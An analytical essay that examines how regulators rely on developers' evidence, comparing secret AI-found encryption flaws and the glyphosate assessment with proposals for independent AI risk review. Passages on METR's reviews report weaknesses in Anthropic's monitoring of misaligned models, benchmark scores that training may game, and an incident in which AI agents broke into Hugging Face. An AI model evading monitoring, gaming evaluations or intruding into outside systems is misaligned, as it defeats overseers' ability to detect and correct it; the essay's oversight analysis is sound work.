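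The NSA's own notice was more alarming. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", and adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement. The notice and the joint statement can both be right if the danger is some years away, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

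### What each confirmation adds

The companies' separate discoveries provide some corroboration, but the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being mistaken, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both found the same weakness, there is about a 1% chance that it isn't real. If they found different ones, there is still a 99% chance that at least one is real, but only a 90% chance that any particular one is. The general claim that some cryptography is weaker than people thought has the same support in both cases, but a claim about a particular algorithm has more support if both companies found the same weakness.

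The work may not have been fully independent either. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that people were already speculating online about AI breakthroughs in late November. A researcher who hears that a rival has found something has more reason to keep looking, and may be more willing to believe a flawed result. The exact dates of discovery would help outsiders judge whether either company could have influenced the other, but the companies are withholding them.

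Government agencies could check the companies' claim themselves, because anyone who receives a mathematical attack can verify it. Anthropic's evidence of the espionage campaign, by contrast, was in its own logs. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. The agencies must also have examined the findings in some detail to judge their urgency. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare", which suggests that the agency took the claim seriously. But it is not publicly known whether NSA staff worked through the attack themselves.

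Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave the firmest confirmation, telling journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner. It is not publicly known whether British mathematicians then checked it, although the centre is part of GCHQ and had access to people who could.

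An agency might call a company's secret claim "valid" after reworking the attack or after only a briefing, but the word is much stronger evidence in the first case. Suppose the claim has a 70% chance of being right. An agency that reworks the attack might call it valid 98% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong, so its confirmation would raise the probability to 98%. An agency that relies on a briefing might call it valid 95% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong, so its confirmation would raise the probability only to about 73%.

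Whitehouse also used the word "new". An intelligence agency is unusually well placed to judge whether a weakness is new, since its spies may have known of a weakness that no academic had published. But the agencies also have an interest in calling the weaknesses new. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them and kept quiet to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, but if it did, neither agency would want to admit it.

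The assessment in NIST's statement of 3 December covered only the results "reported by Anthropic", which Soghoian takes to mean the published lattice papers. The statement is easy to mistake for another confirmation because it mentions both Anthropic and the NSA.

The companies' plans are better evidence that they believe what they say. Their move to post-quantum cryptography was several years away, and they have brought it forward to the first half of 2027, even though doing so is expensive and disruptive. The NCSC kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse said the discovery showed that its deadlines "aren't optional". He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

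Other experts have had to guess which algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the methods the NSA told operators to remove that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not say this, and that none of those methods is approved for US national security systems, so the NSA may just have been enforcing existing rules. Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. This supports Valsorda's inference if the source had seen the findings, but the source may only have been repeating what Valsorda wrote.

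### Secrecy and later checks

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most software flaws. A company can often fix a flaw in its program with an update, but a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics remains until every system that uses the algorithm has switched to another. US government agencies have until 2035 to finish switching. Even naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, and the companies note that developers outside the United States are also doing such research. Defenders can follow the main advice, which is to adopt post-quantum cryptography, without knowing which older method is weak.

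Organisations need to know the details of the findings to decide what to replace first. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's guidance offers longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a possible temporary measure for systems that cannot switch yet, but an organisation cannot tell how urgently it needs them. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. As he understands it, the experts who know the details can't correct false rumours because they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Prince had advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), he later walked back his strong warnings and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

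The companies could keep the details of their attacks secret for now and still let outsiders check the mathematics later. In April Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its reports on unfixed software flaws, but the joint statement on cryptography contains none. Both companies could publish fingerprints of full accounts of their attacks now and release the accounts later, adding a long random number to each account so that nobody can test guesses against its fingerprint. If they had published the fingerprints before learning of each other's work, the accounts would also have shown whether they had found the same thing.

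A company risks nothing by sealing a false account if it never releases that account, so the fingerprint needs to come with a date for publishing the account, such as when the most important systems have switched. The companies did not give a date in their statement.

A demonstration could provide evidence sooner. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Green's blog explains that the attack breaks a weakened version of HAWK within hours, so anyone can run the code and see it recover keys. If the company kept an attack secret, outsiders could send it new public keys and ask for the matching private ones. But this works only if the attack is fast enough to run. The best published attacks on a 256-bit elliptic curve need roughly 2¹²⁸ operations. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if a new method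 needed 2¹⁰⁰, which is 268 million times faster but still far too slow to run. A demonstration would also reveal which algorithm was weak.

The NSA and the NCSC could, at much less risk, state whether their own mathematicians had reproduced the attack. The public could then judge how far to trust the word "valid" without attackers learning where to look.

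## An older case: company evidence in the assessment of glyphosate

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of an official judgement on AI came from a company, because the drafts and comments are private. For glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, lawsuits and published files show much of what the manufacturers wrote and what officials did with it. Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, developed glyphosate and sold it as Roundup.

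The main dispute is over whether glyphosate causes cancer. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2017 a committee of the EU's chemicals agency unanimously decided against classifying it as a carcinogen (Oireachtas, 2017).

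### How the EU approves a pesticide

The manufacturer has to pay for the tests and show that its product is safe. EFSA's *Statement regarding the EU assessment of glyphosate and the so-called "Monsanto papers"* (2017) sets out the procedure. The applicant submits a dossier with its own safety studies and a review of scientific journal articles. One member state, called the rapporteur, checks the dossier and drafts an assessment. EFSA then collects comments from the public and the other member states, asks the applicant for more information, holds expert meetings and publishes a conclusion. The European Commission and the member states make the final decision.

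The evidence therefore comes largely from the companies, but their laboratories must follow international test guidelines and a system of audits called Good Laboratory Practice. The United States introduced this system in the late 1970s after widespread fraud in safety testing. Officials receive full study reports with the raw data, so they can redo the analysis.

In the 2015 assessment, the applicants were a group of manufacturers called the Glyphosate Task Force, and Germany was the rapporteur. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) covered the risks to health, and its environment agency (UBA) reviewed published studies of the risks to wildlife and the environment.

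### How much the German authority copied

Nine members of the European Parliament, from socialist, green and left-wing groups, commissioned a study of how much of the German assessment came from the dossier. In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used software to compare three parts of the assessment with the dossier. They then read the matching passages and called it plagiarism where they judged that the authority had presented the text as its own. Two outside plagiarism experts checked samples.

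| Part of the assessment | Authority | Copied | Copied and presented as the authority's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: manufacturers' studies | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Health: published studies | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Environment: published studies | UBA | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Summary and proposed decision | Several | 11.4% | No separate figure |

Burtscher-Schaden works for the environmental group Global 2000, which campaigns against glyphosate, and the study came out the day before Parliament voted on recommendations for pesticide approval. But both documents and the raw data are public, so anyone can check the percentages.

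The highest figure, 81.4%, is the least troubling, because BfR had told readers that it was keeping the manufacturers' descriptions of their own studies and had added its comments in italics. It gave no such warning for the published studies. The manufacturers had graded the reliability of these studies on a four-point scale, and BfR's assessment contained 58 of the grades, all unchanged from the dossier. They included a grade of "not reliable" for every study that linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

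BfR copied much of its explanation of how it had reviewed the literature from the manufacturers' account of how they had reviewed it. One heading had named two Monsanto reviewers, and BfR replaced it with "Additional comments".

Someone at BfR may have checked the grades, even though all 58 were identical to the manufacturers'. An independent reviewer who agreed with the manufacturers 95% of the time would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 58, but one who agreed 99% of the time would have a 56% chance. BfR may also have deleted some grades it disagreed with, which would remove them from the count. Readers could not tell whether BfR had agreed after a careful review or without one, and most did not know to ask.

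The epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser was one of those misled. In a 2015 opinion for the German parliament, he accused BfR of falsifying the contents of studies, apparently without realising that the manufacturers had written the passages.

BfR copied about 94% of its chapter on damage to DNA from the dossier but left out the name of Larry Kier, the toxicologist whom the dossier credited with the literature review. Kier had also co-written a 2013 journal article on the safety of glyphosate, and the Glyphosate Task Force had paid for it. Readers who saw that BfR and the article agreed could have mistaken them for two independent judgements, although Kier had contributed to both.

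### The authorities' defence

BfR and EFSA had already defended the practice in September 2017, when accusations of copying made front pages across the EU. BfR's *Glyphosate assessment* argues that authorities around the world include passages from applicants' dossiers after critical review and have no reason to rewrite a correct summary. BfR said it had deleted or replaced many statements it considered wrong, and that the judgement on cancer rested mainly on a later addendum, in which it had re-examined the original studies after IARC's classification.

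EFSA (2017) also considered it normal and necessary for parts of a company's dossier to appear in the draft. It said that more than 70 experts from public bodies in the EU and Norway took part in the review that followed. It called the accusations part of an orchestrated campaign.

The authorities are right that rewording a correct summary would not make an assessment more independent. Copying seems to have been common, since Bavaria's public broadcaster found unattributed copying in 15 of 25 assessments of other pesticides. But UBA worked from the same dossier and gave its own scores beside the manufacturers' scores, so an authority could avoid copying.

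The defence is weaker on attribution. In 2015 the German agriculture ministry falsely told parliament that the relevant chapters on scientific literature contained only assessments by BfR's staff. The head of EFSA's pesticides unit later cited BfR's italicised comments as proof of independent review, but his examples came from the chapters on manufacturers' studies, not the disputed ones. BfR's president then argued that the assessment was an administrative document for other authorities and did not have to meet the standards of a scientific publication, but those authorities also need to know whose judgement they are reading.

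### Tumours in mice

Even openly attributed copying can pass on a mistake. In a 2009 study by the manufacturer Nufarm, 0, 1, 2 and 5 mice had malignant lymphoma in the groups with no, low, medium and high exposure. The dossier reported no treatment-related findings. BfR copied this and at first agreed in its own comment that there had been no increase. In March 2015 it acknowledged a weak increase that was not statistically significant, and five months later it found that the increase with dose was significant.

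The choice of statistical test can explain such a reversal. Suppose each group had 50 mice. Comparing only the high-dose group (5 cases) with the unexposed group (0 cases) gives a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance of 0.05. A test for a trend across all four groups gives about 0.01.

In its addendum, BfR reported eight statistically significant increases in tumours across the manufacturers' mouse studies. It had missed seven of them earlier because it relied on the statistics in the study reports. It then dismissed the increases as chance results and kept its conclusion.

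Weber and Burtscher-Schaden argue that copying clearly explains why the German authority, BfR, and IARC disagreed. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that relying on the companies' analysis delayed the discovery of the increases. BfR kept its conclusion after redoing the statistics, so the remaining disagreement was about how to interpret the tumours. An authority that has already published a favourable draft may be reluctant to change its mind, but that is a different problem from copying.

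### The review that Monsanto helped write

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who all worked outside Monsanto, published a review concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer made Monsanto's internal emails public. In a 2015 email, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto do the writing, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

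Bayer denies that Monsanto ghostwrote the review, and points out that its acknowledgements thank Monsanto scientists for their contributions. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he had broken its rules on ghostwriting. The 2015 email is also a recollection, written many years after the review. But according to Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), employees congratulated one another in other emails on their work on the manuscript, including "writing" it. The review disclosed that Monsanto had helped, but not that Monsanto staff had written any of the text.

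Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who wrote the Undark article, had found that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of academic publications on glyphosate and that the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its origin. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand continued to cite it without a caveat after 2017. Some Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed it. One reason editors gave for keeping the review was that the journal had never retracted it.

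Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly until Kaurov and Oreskes did in July 2025 (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). He retracted the review that November, mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently co-written it without being named. He also criticised its authors for relying on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies when others existed.

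### Whether the conclusion still stands

The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, and van den Berg took no position on whether it does. Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that glyphosate was safe, then treated the review as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Their estimate would rise to 80%. If Monsanto would have arranged a favourable review almost regardless of the facts, the ratio might be only 1.2, and the estimate should fall back to about 55%. It should not fall below 50% just because Monsanto hid its role, since a company with a safe product would also benefit from a favourable review that seemed independent.

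In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues want the journal to reverse its decision. The 66 signatories include academics, consultants and current or former employees of chemical companies. They argue that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not share them, and that later reviewers with access to those studies reached the same conclusion.

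Two of those later reviews are poor choices as independent support. A Monsanto employee openly co-wrote the first, from 2015, and its lead author, Helmut Greim, signed the editorial. In June, Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that the publisher was investigating the 2015 review and Kier's 2013 article. The authors who commented stood by their work. Williams himself led the second review, from 2016, and its authors later had to correct their disclosures about Monsanto's involvement.

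The regulators' own assessments are stronger evidence. In 2017 EFSA considered whether its conclusion would change if Monsanto had ghostwritten the 2000 review and Kier's article, and decided it would not. The two were among about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and both summarised studies whose raw data officials already had. Officials had also disagreed with the manufacturers, rejecting several company studies as deficient and concluding that limits on glyphosate in food should take short-term health effects into account.

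EFSA was less convincing about Greim's review. It said officials had not considered the review and had mentioned it only in the addendum, but BfR had called that addendum the central basis for the cancer assessment. The mention means that the people making the judgement had the review available, though it does not prove that they relied on it.

BfR also listed eight national and international bodies that had found no reason to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. Their separate analyses can catch a mistake in the statistics, but if a laboratory had recorded its tumours wrongly, all the bodies that used its study would share the error. Studies of people are a better check on that kind of error. In 2018, the Agricultural Health Study, a US government-funded study of more than 54,000 pesticide users, found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Other such studies have found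 a link, so the dispute continues, but it does not depend on who wrote the 2000 review.

### The EU's transparency reform

More than a million Europeans signed a petition in 2017 calling for a ban on glyphosate and for regulators to rely on studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU did not ban glyphosate and instead passed Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied to new applications since March 2021. Companies still pay for the tests under the regulation.

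Companies and laboratories must now notify EFSA of a study before it starts. If an applicant leaves out a notified study, or submits one that was never notified, it must give a valid reason or face delays. These rules make it harder to repeat a test until the result is favourable. If each study has a 50% chance of detecting a real harm, a company that runs three has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one that misses it. Without a register of studies, the company could submit only that one.

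EFSA must also publish the studies and data behind an application early in the process, except details that qualify as confidential, and invite comments, so outsiders can check the statistics before officials reach a conclusion. In serious controversies, the Commission can ask EFSA to order its own studies to verify the evidence. The regulation does not require authorities to mark text they copy from a dossier.

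The next glyphosate assessment began too early for these rules to apply. According to the Glyphosate Renewal Group's *Application for Approval Renewal for an Active Substance* (2020), Bayer applied on behalf of the manufacturers in December 2019. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden shared the rapporteur's job this time. Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Finds No Critical Health Concerns for Herbicide Glyphosate* reported that in 2023 EFSA again found no critical concerns, although it identified gaps in the data. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years.

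### How AI assessment differs

European pesticide regulators had standard test methods and a legal right to the data, and a company that withheld required studies could not get approval. AI assessors often have neither standard methods nor a right to the data. AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and CAISI's scores on a common software test differ from other evaluators' partly because they each set up the test differently. The EU's AI Act is a partial exception, since it lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models.

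A pesticide also stays the same substance for decades, so officials can reanalyze an old study with a better statistical test, as BfR did. AI developers replace their models within months, so a mistake in an assessment may be discovered only after the model is out of use.

But standard methods can favour companies. The manufacturers graded studies on a scale on which only those done under Good Laboratory Practice can receive the top mark. Academic laboratories seldom work under that system, so their studies are at a disadvantage however good they are. An AI standard that required privileged access to a model would put outside researchers at the same disadvantage.

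BfR copied the manufacturers' judgements even though it had a legal right to data, but outsiders could discover the copying because the files were published. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden could compare the dossier with the assessment, and EFSA publishes the comments it receives on a draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the eighteen companies that commented on a draft but does not show what changes they asked for.

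## Ways to make assessments less dependent on developers

Publishing drafts and comments would help outsiders trace a company's influence on an official text, but checking the company's evidence requires someone independent to see it. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, saw more than most outsiders when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models in October 2026. METR is not a government body, but officials who rely on developers' evidence face the same problems.

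### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic reached this conclusion because it considered its models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, thought severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and expected its safeguards to prevent much of the harm that misaligned models might attempt.

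Three METR reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

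The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But they agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason a reviewer agrees with a company that a risk is low affects how long that conclusion will hold. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, a harmful aim, and safeguards that fail. A company might put the chances of these three conditions at 1%, 5% and 20%, which multiply to 0.01%. A reviewer who accepts only the first figure might put the other two at 30% and 60%, which gives 0.18%. Both could call the risk low. If the next model is 80% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the company's estimate rises to 0.8%, but the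 reviewer's rises to about 14%.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry that read only the public version, however carefully, would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but even a justified omission can make the remaining evidence look too favourable.

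METR had separated the conclusion from the evidence even more clearly in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

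An official who cites a review like these needs to report METR's verdict on the conclusion separately from its verdict on the evidence. "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be a true summary of either review, but it would suggest that METR had found Anthropic's evidence convincing. In the May case, METR's tests were a second source of support for the conclusion, while its review showed that the survey provided very little support. The official also needs to give the date, because an argument based on a model's limited capabilities may not apply to the next model.

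### What each remedy changes

METR had no control over what Anthropic put in the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review. The table compares five proposals for giving outsiders more independence or showing readers how independent those outsiders were.

| Remedy | How it works | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside companies | Outsiders get access similar to an employee's | Access, design and running of tests | The company's consent, its thresholds, redactions, the small pool of experts |
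| Audits with assurance levels | A common scale shows how deeply an auditor looked | Access and running of tests, at the higher levels | The company's thresholds, who pays, the small pool of experts |
| Licensed verification organisations | A government approves and supervises private assessors | Thresholds and publication, if the licence covers them | Who pays, unless the fee comes from a common fund; the small pool of experts |
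| Audit cards | Assessors publish who tested what, and on whose terms | None | All five points, money and experts, though readers can see them |
| Source labels | Official reports mark claims that developers supplied | None | All five points, money and experts, though readers are less likely to count a claim twice |

### Assessors inside companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and that it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR had begun the misalignment review under the earlier terms.

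Assessors who work inside a company can question staff, follow up on surprises and compare what the company tells them with what they see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a pilot in March in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its AI agents. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

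Assessors who work on site may still not get full access. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

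METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, gave the first results of its closer access to Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of its report than in the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with this figure, but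 a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3.

Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

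METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has to trust METR's interpretation, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's, but another assessor might disagree with it. A government institute with the same access could say whether it agreed with METR, without publishing the redacted evidence.

The main drawbacks of embedding are the staff time and vetting it requires and the risk that trade secrets leak. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that assessors could agree not to work for a competitor for some time afterwards. Some senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined. The paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw before the assessors publish. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would also let it cancel assessments it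 disliked, so the published assessments would look better than the average.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

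The point about authority is right. Amodei had compared embedded assessors with bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The objection about social ties is harder to judge. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's report a month after the essay, which is evidence that these ties have not stopped it from speaking out. They could still affect smaller decisions, such as how to interpret ambiguous evidence, and most of that evidence is now secret.

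Staffing is a problem even if nobody is biased. Teams of six at five leading developers would require 30 people who understand these systems, and many of the obvious candidates work for the developers. If METR supplied all five teams, any mistake in its methods could affect all five assessments.

### Audits and licensed verifiers

A company can call its model "audited" whether an outsider spent a week reading documents or a year examining its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Each higher level gives the auditor more independence in access and testing, but costs more and exposes more of the company's secrets.

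Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors can apply settled accounting rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. An assurance level would show how thoroughly an auditor had looked, even if the auditor had not known what to look for. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence public so that researchers can work out better standards. Anthropic's redactions show how much companies would resist this for commercial reasons.

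Her objection is strongest for misalignment. An auditor can already check simpler claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or told the government about an incident. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. These audits can reveal broken promises, but each developer still decides how much to promise in its framework.

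Licensing would give a government more influence over the standard. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy a licensed regulator's services. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. A licence could require the regulator to use official thresholds and publish unwelcome findings, and the government could revoke the licence of a regulator that was too lenient.

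The main objection is that companies would choose the most lenient verifier. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals would counter such "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Evaluators also could have no financial ties to the company. An evaluator whom the company pays directly would not fully meet that condition, because a fee is a financial tie.

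An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these details matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, instead assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The share of factories that auditors falsely reported as meeting the pollution standard fell by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The assignment and the central fund would be easy to copy in AI assessment. Repeating the measurements would be harder for the reasons Cotra gives, although a second team could at least rerun a sample of the tests.

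Governments could also do the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed American framework, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Government assessors would not need to win clients, but their government would still have its own interests, as the Commerce Department did in the tests of DeepSeek. Governments would also have to compete with developers for experts.

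### Audit cards and source labels

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a less demanding remedy in *Audit Cards*. Assessors would attach a standard record to each result, stating who they are, what they examined, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. The researchers found that most existing evaluation reports omitted important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access assessors had.

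METR's notices about vetoes and redactions already contain much of what a card would. A card for AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra would record that AISI had the network built, that the model ran without its cyber safeguards, and that OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical". These facts are all public, but they are spread across several documents.

Filling in a card takes little time, though confidentiality agreements may prevent assessors from completing every line. A more serious objection is that a card does not change the terms it records. If a developer allows only two days of testing, recording that limit does not improve the test. A completed card may even make a weak assessment look rigorous to people who do not read it. Cards would be most useful if officials refused to rely on results without one, because developers would then have a reason to offer terms that looked reasonable on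 the card.

Labels help readers of official reports see where a claim comes from, since they will rarely look up the developer's own documentation. The asterisks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are a good start, but they appear beside the references and don't show what the writers did with a company's claim. A better label would give both the source of the claim and how it was checked, for instance "developer's test, reviewed but not repeated". It should also appear in the summary, where findings are most likely to be stated without their source.

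Writers might object that such labels clutter the text, and developers might object that they cast doubt on accurate results. It is also unclear how well labels would work, since people in Yousif's experiments barely discounted repeated claims. Connor Desai's work suggests that a few words about the developer's method may help more than a symbol. Even if most readers ignored the labels, a journalist or another official could use them to count the sources in minutes.

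### What EU law allows

All these remedies depend on a developer's cooperation unless a law requires it. AISI has no legal power to compel cooperation, but the European Commission does under the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office can demand the documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. If the information is insufficient, the office can test the model itself. It can also test the most powerful models to investigate serious risks at the European level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

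The Commission can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to test the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict or withdraw a model.

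These powers largely remove the developer's control over access and let officials design and run their own tests. They do less to change who decides how much risk is acceptable. Most leading developers have signed the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Under the code, each company writes its own safety framework, defines the levels of risk it will accept, evaluates its model and sends the AI Office a report. The Commission therefore usually starts from a developer's account and needs staff who can tell when that account is inadequate.

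The code requires outside evaluators, as *Embedded Assessments* notes, but with exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few experts, but it means a shortage of assessors increases reliance on developers. California's law also leaves the state relying on developers' evidence, although the state learns more than it did before. Developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

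The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. By early December there was little public record of it using this power. This is weak evidence that it was inactive, because the Commission can request documents without announcing it and has to protect trade secrets. The Act covers models that a company places on the European market, so the Commission would probably find it harder to demand access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations.

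The Commission could publish how many requests it had sent and how many models it had tested, without naming the companies, to make its use of the powers easier to judge. A register of planned AI tests, like the one for studies in the EU's pesticide reform, would make it harder for a developer to report only favourable results.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed requiring American developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them in public. In November, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before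 using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Mandatory testing would end the developer's control over access, and embedded evaluators would have more say in how tests are run. The power to block training would also give adverse findings consequences, which the Belfer Center researchers found most of them lack. Somebody would still have to set the thresholds for which training is risky and when a model is "much stronger". If the government uses a developer's own scores to set them, it will depend on the developer when deciding whether to use its powers. The plan would also increase demand for the same few experts.

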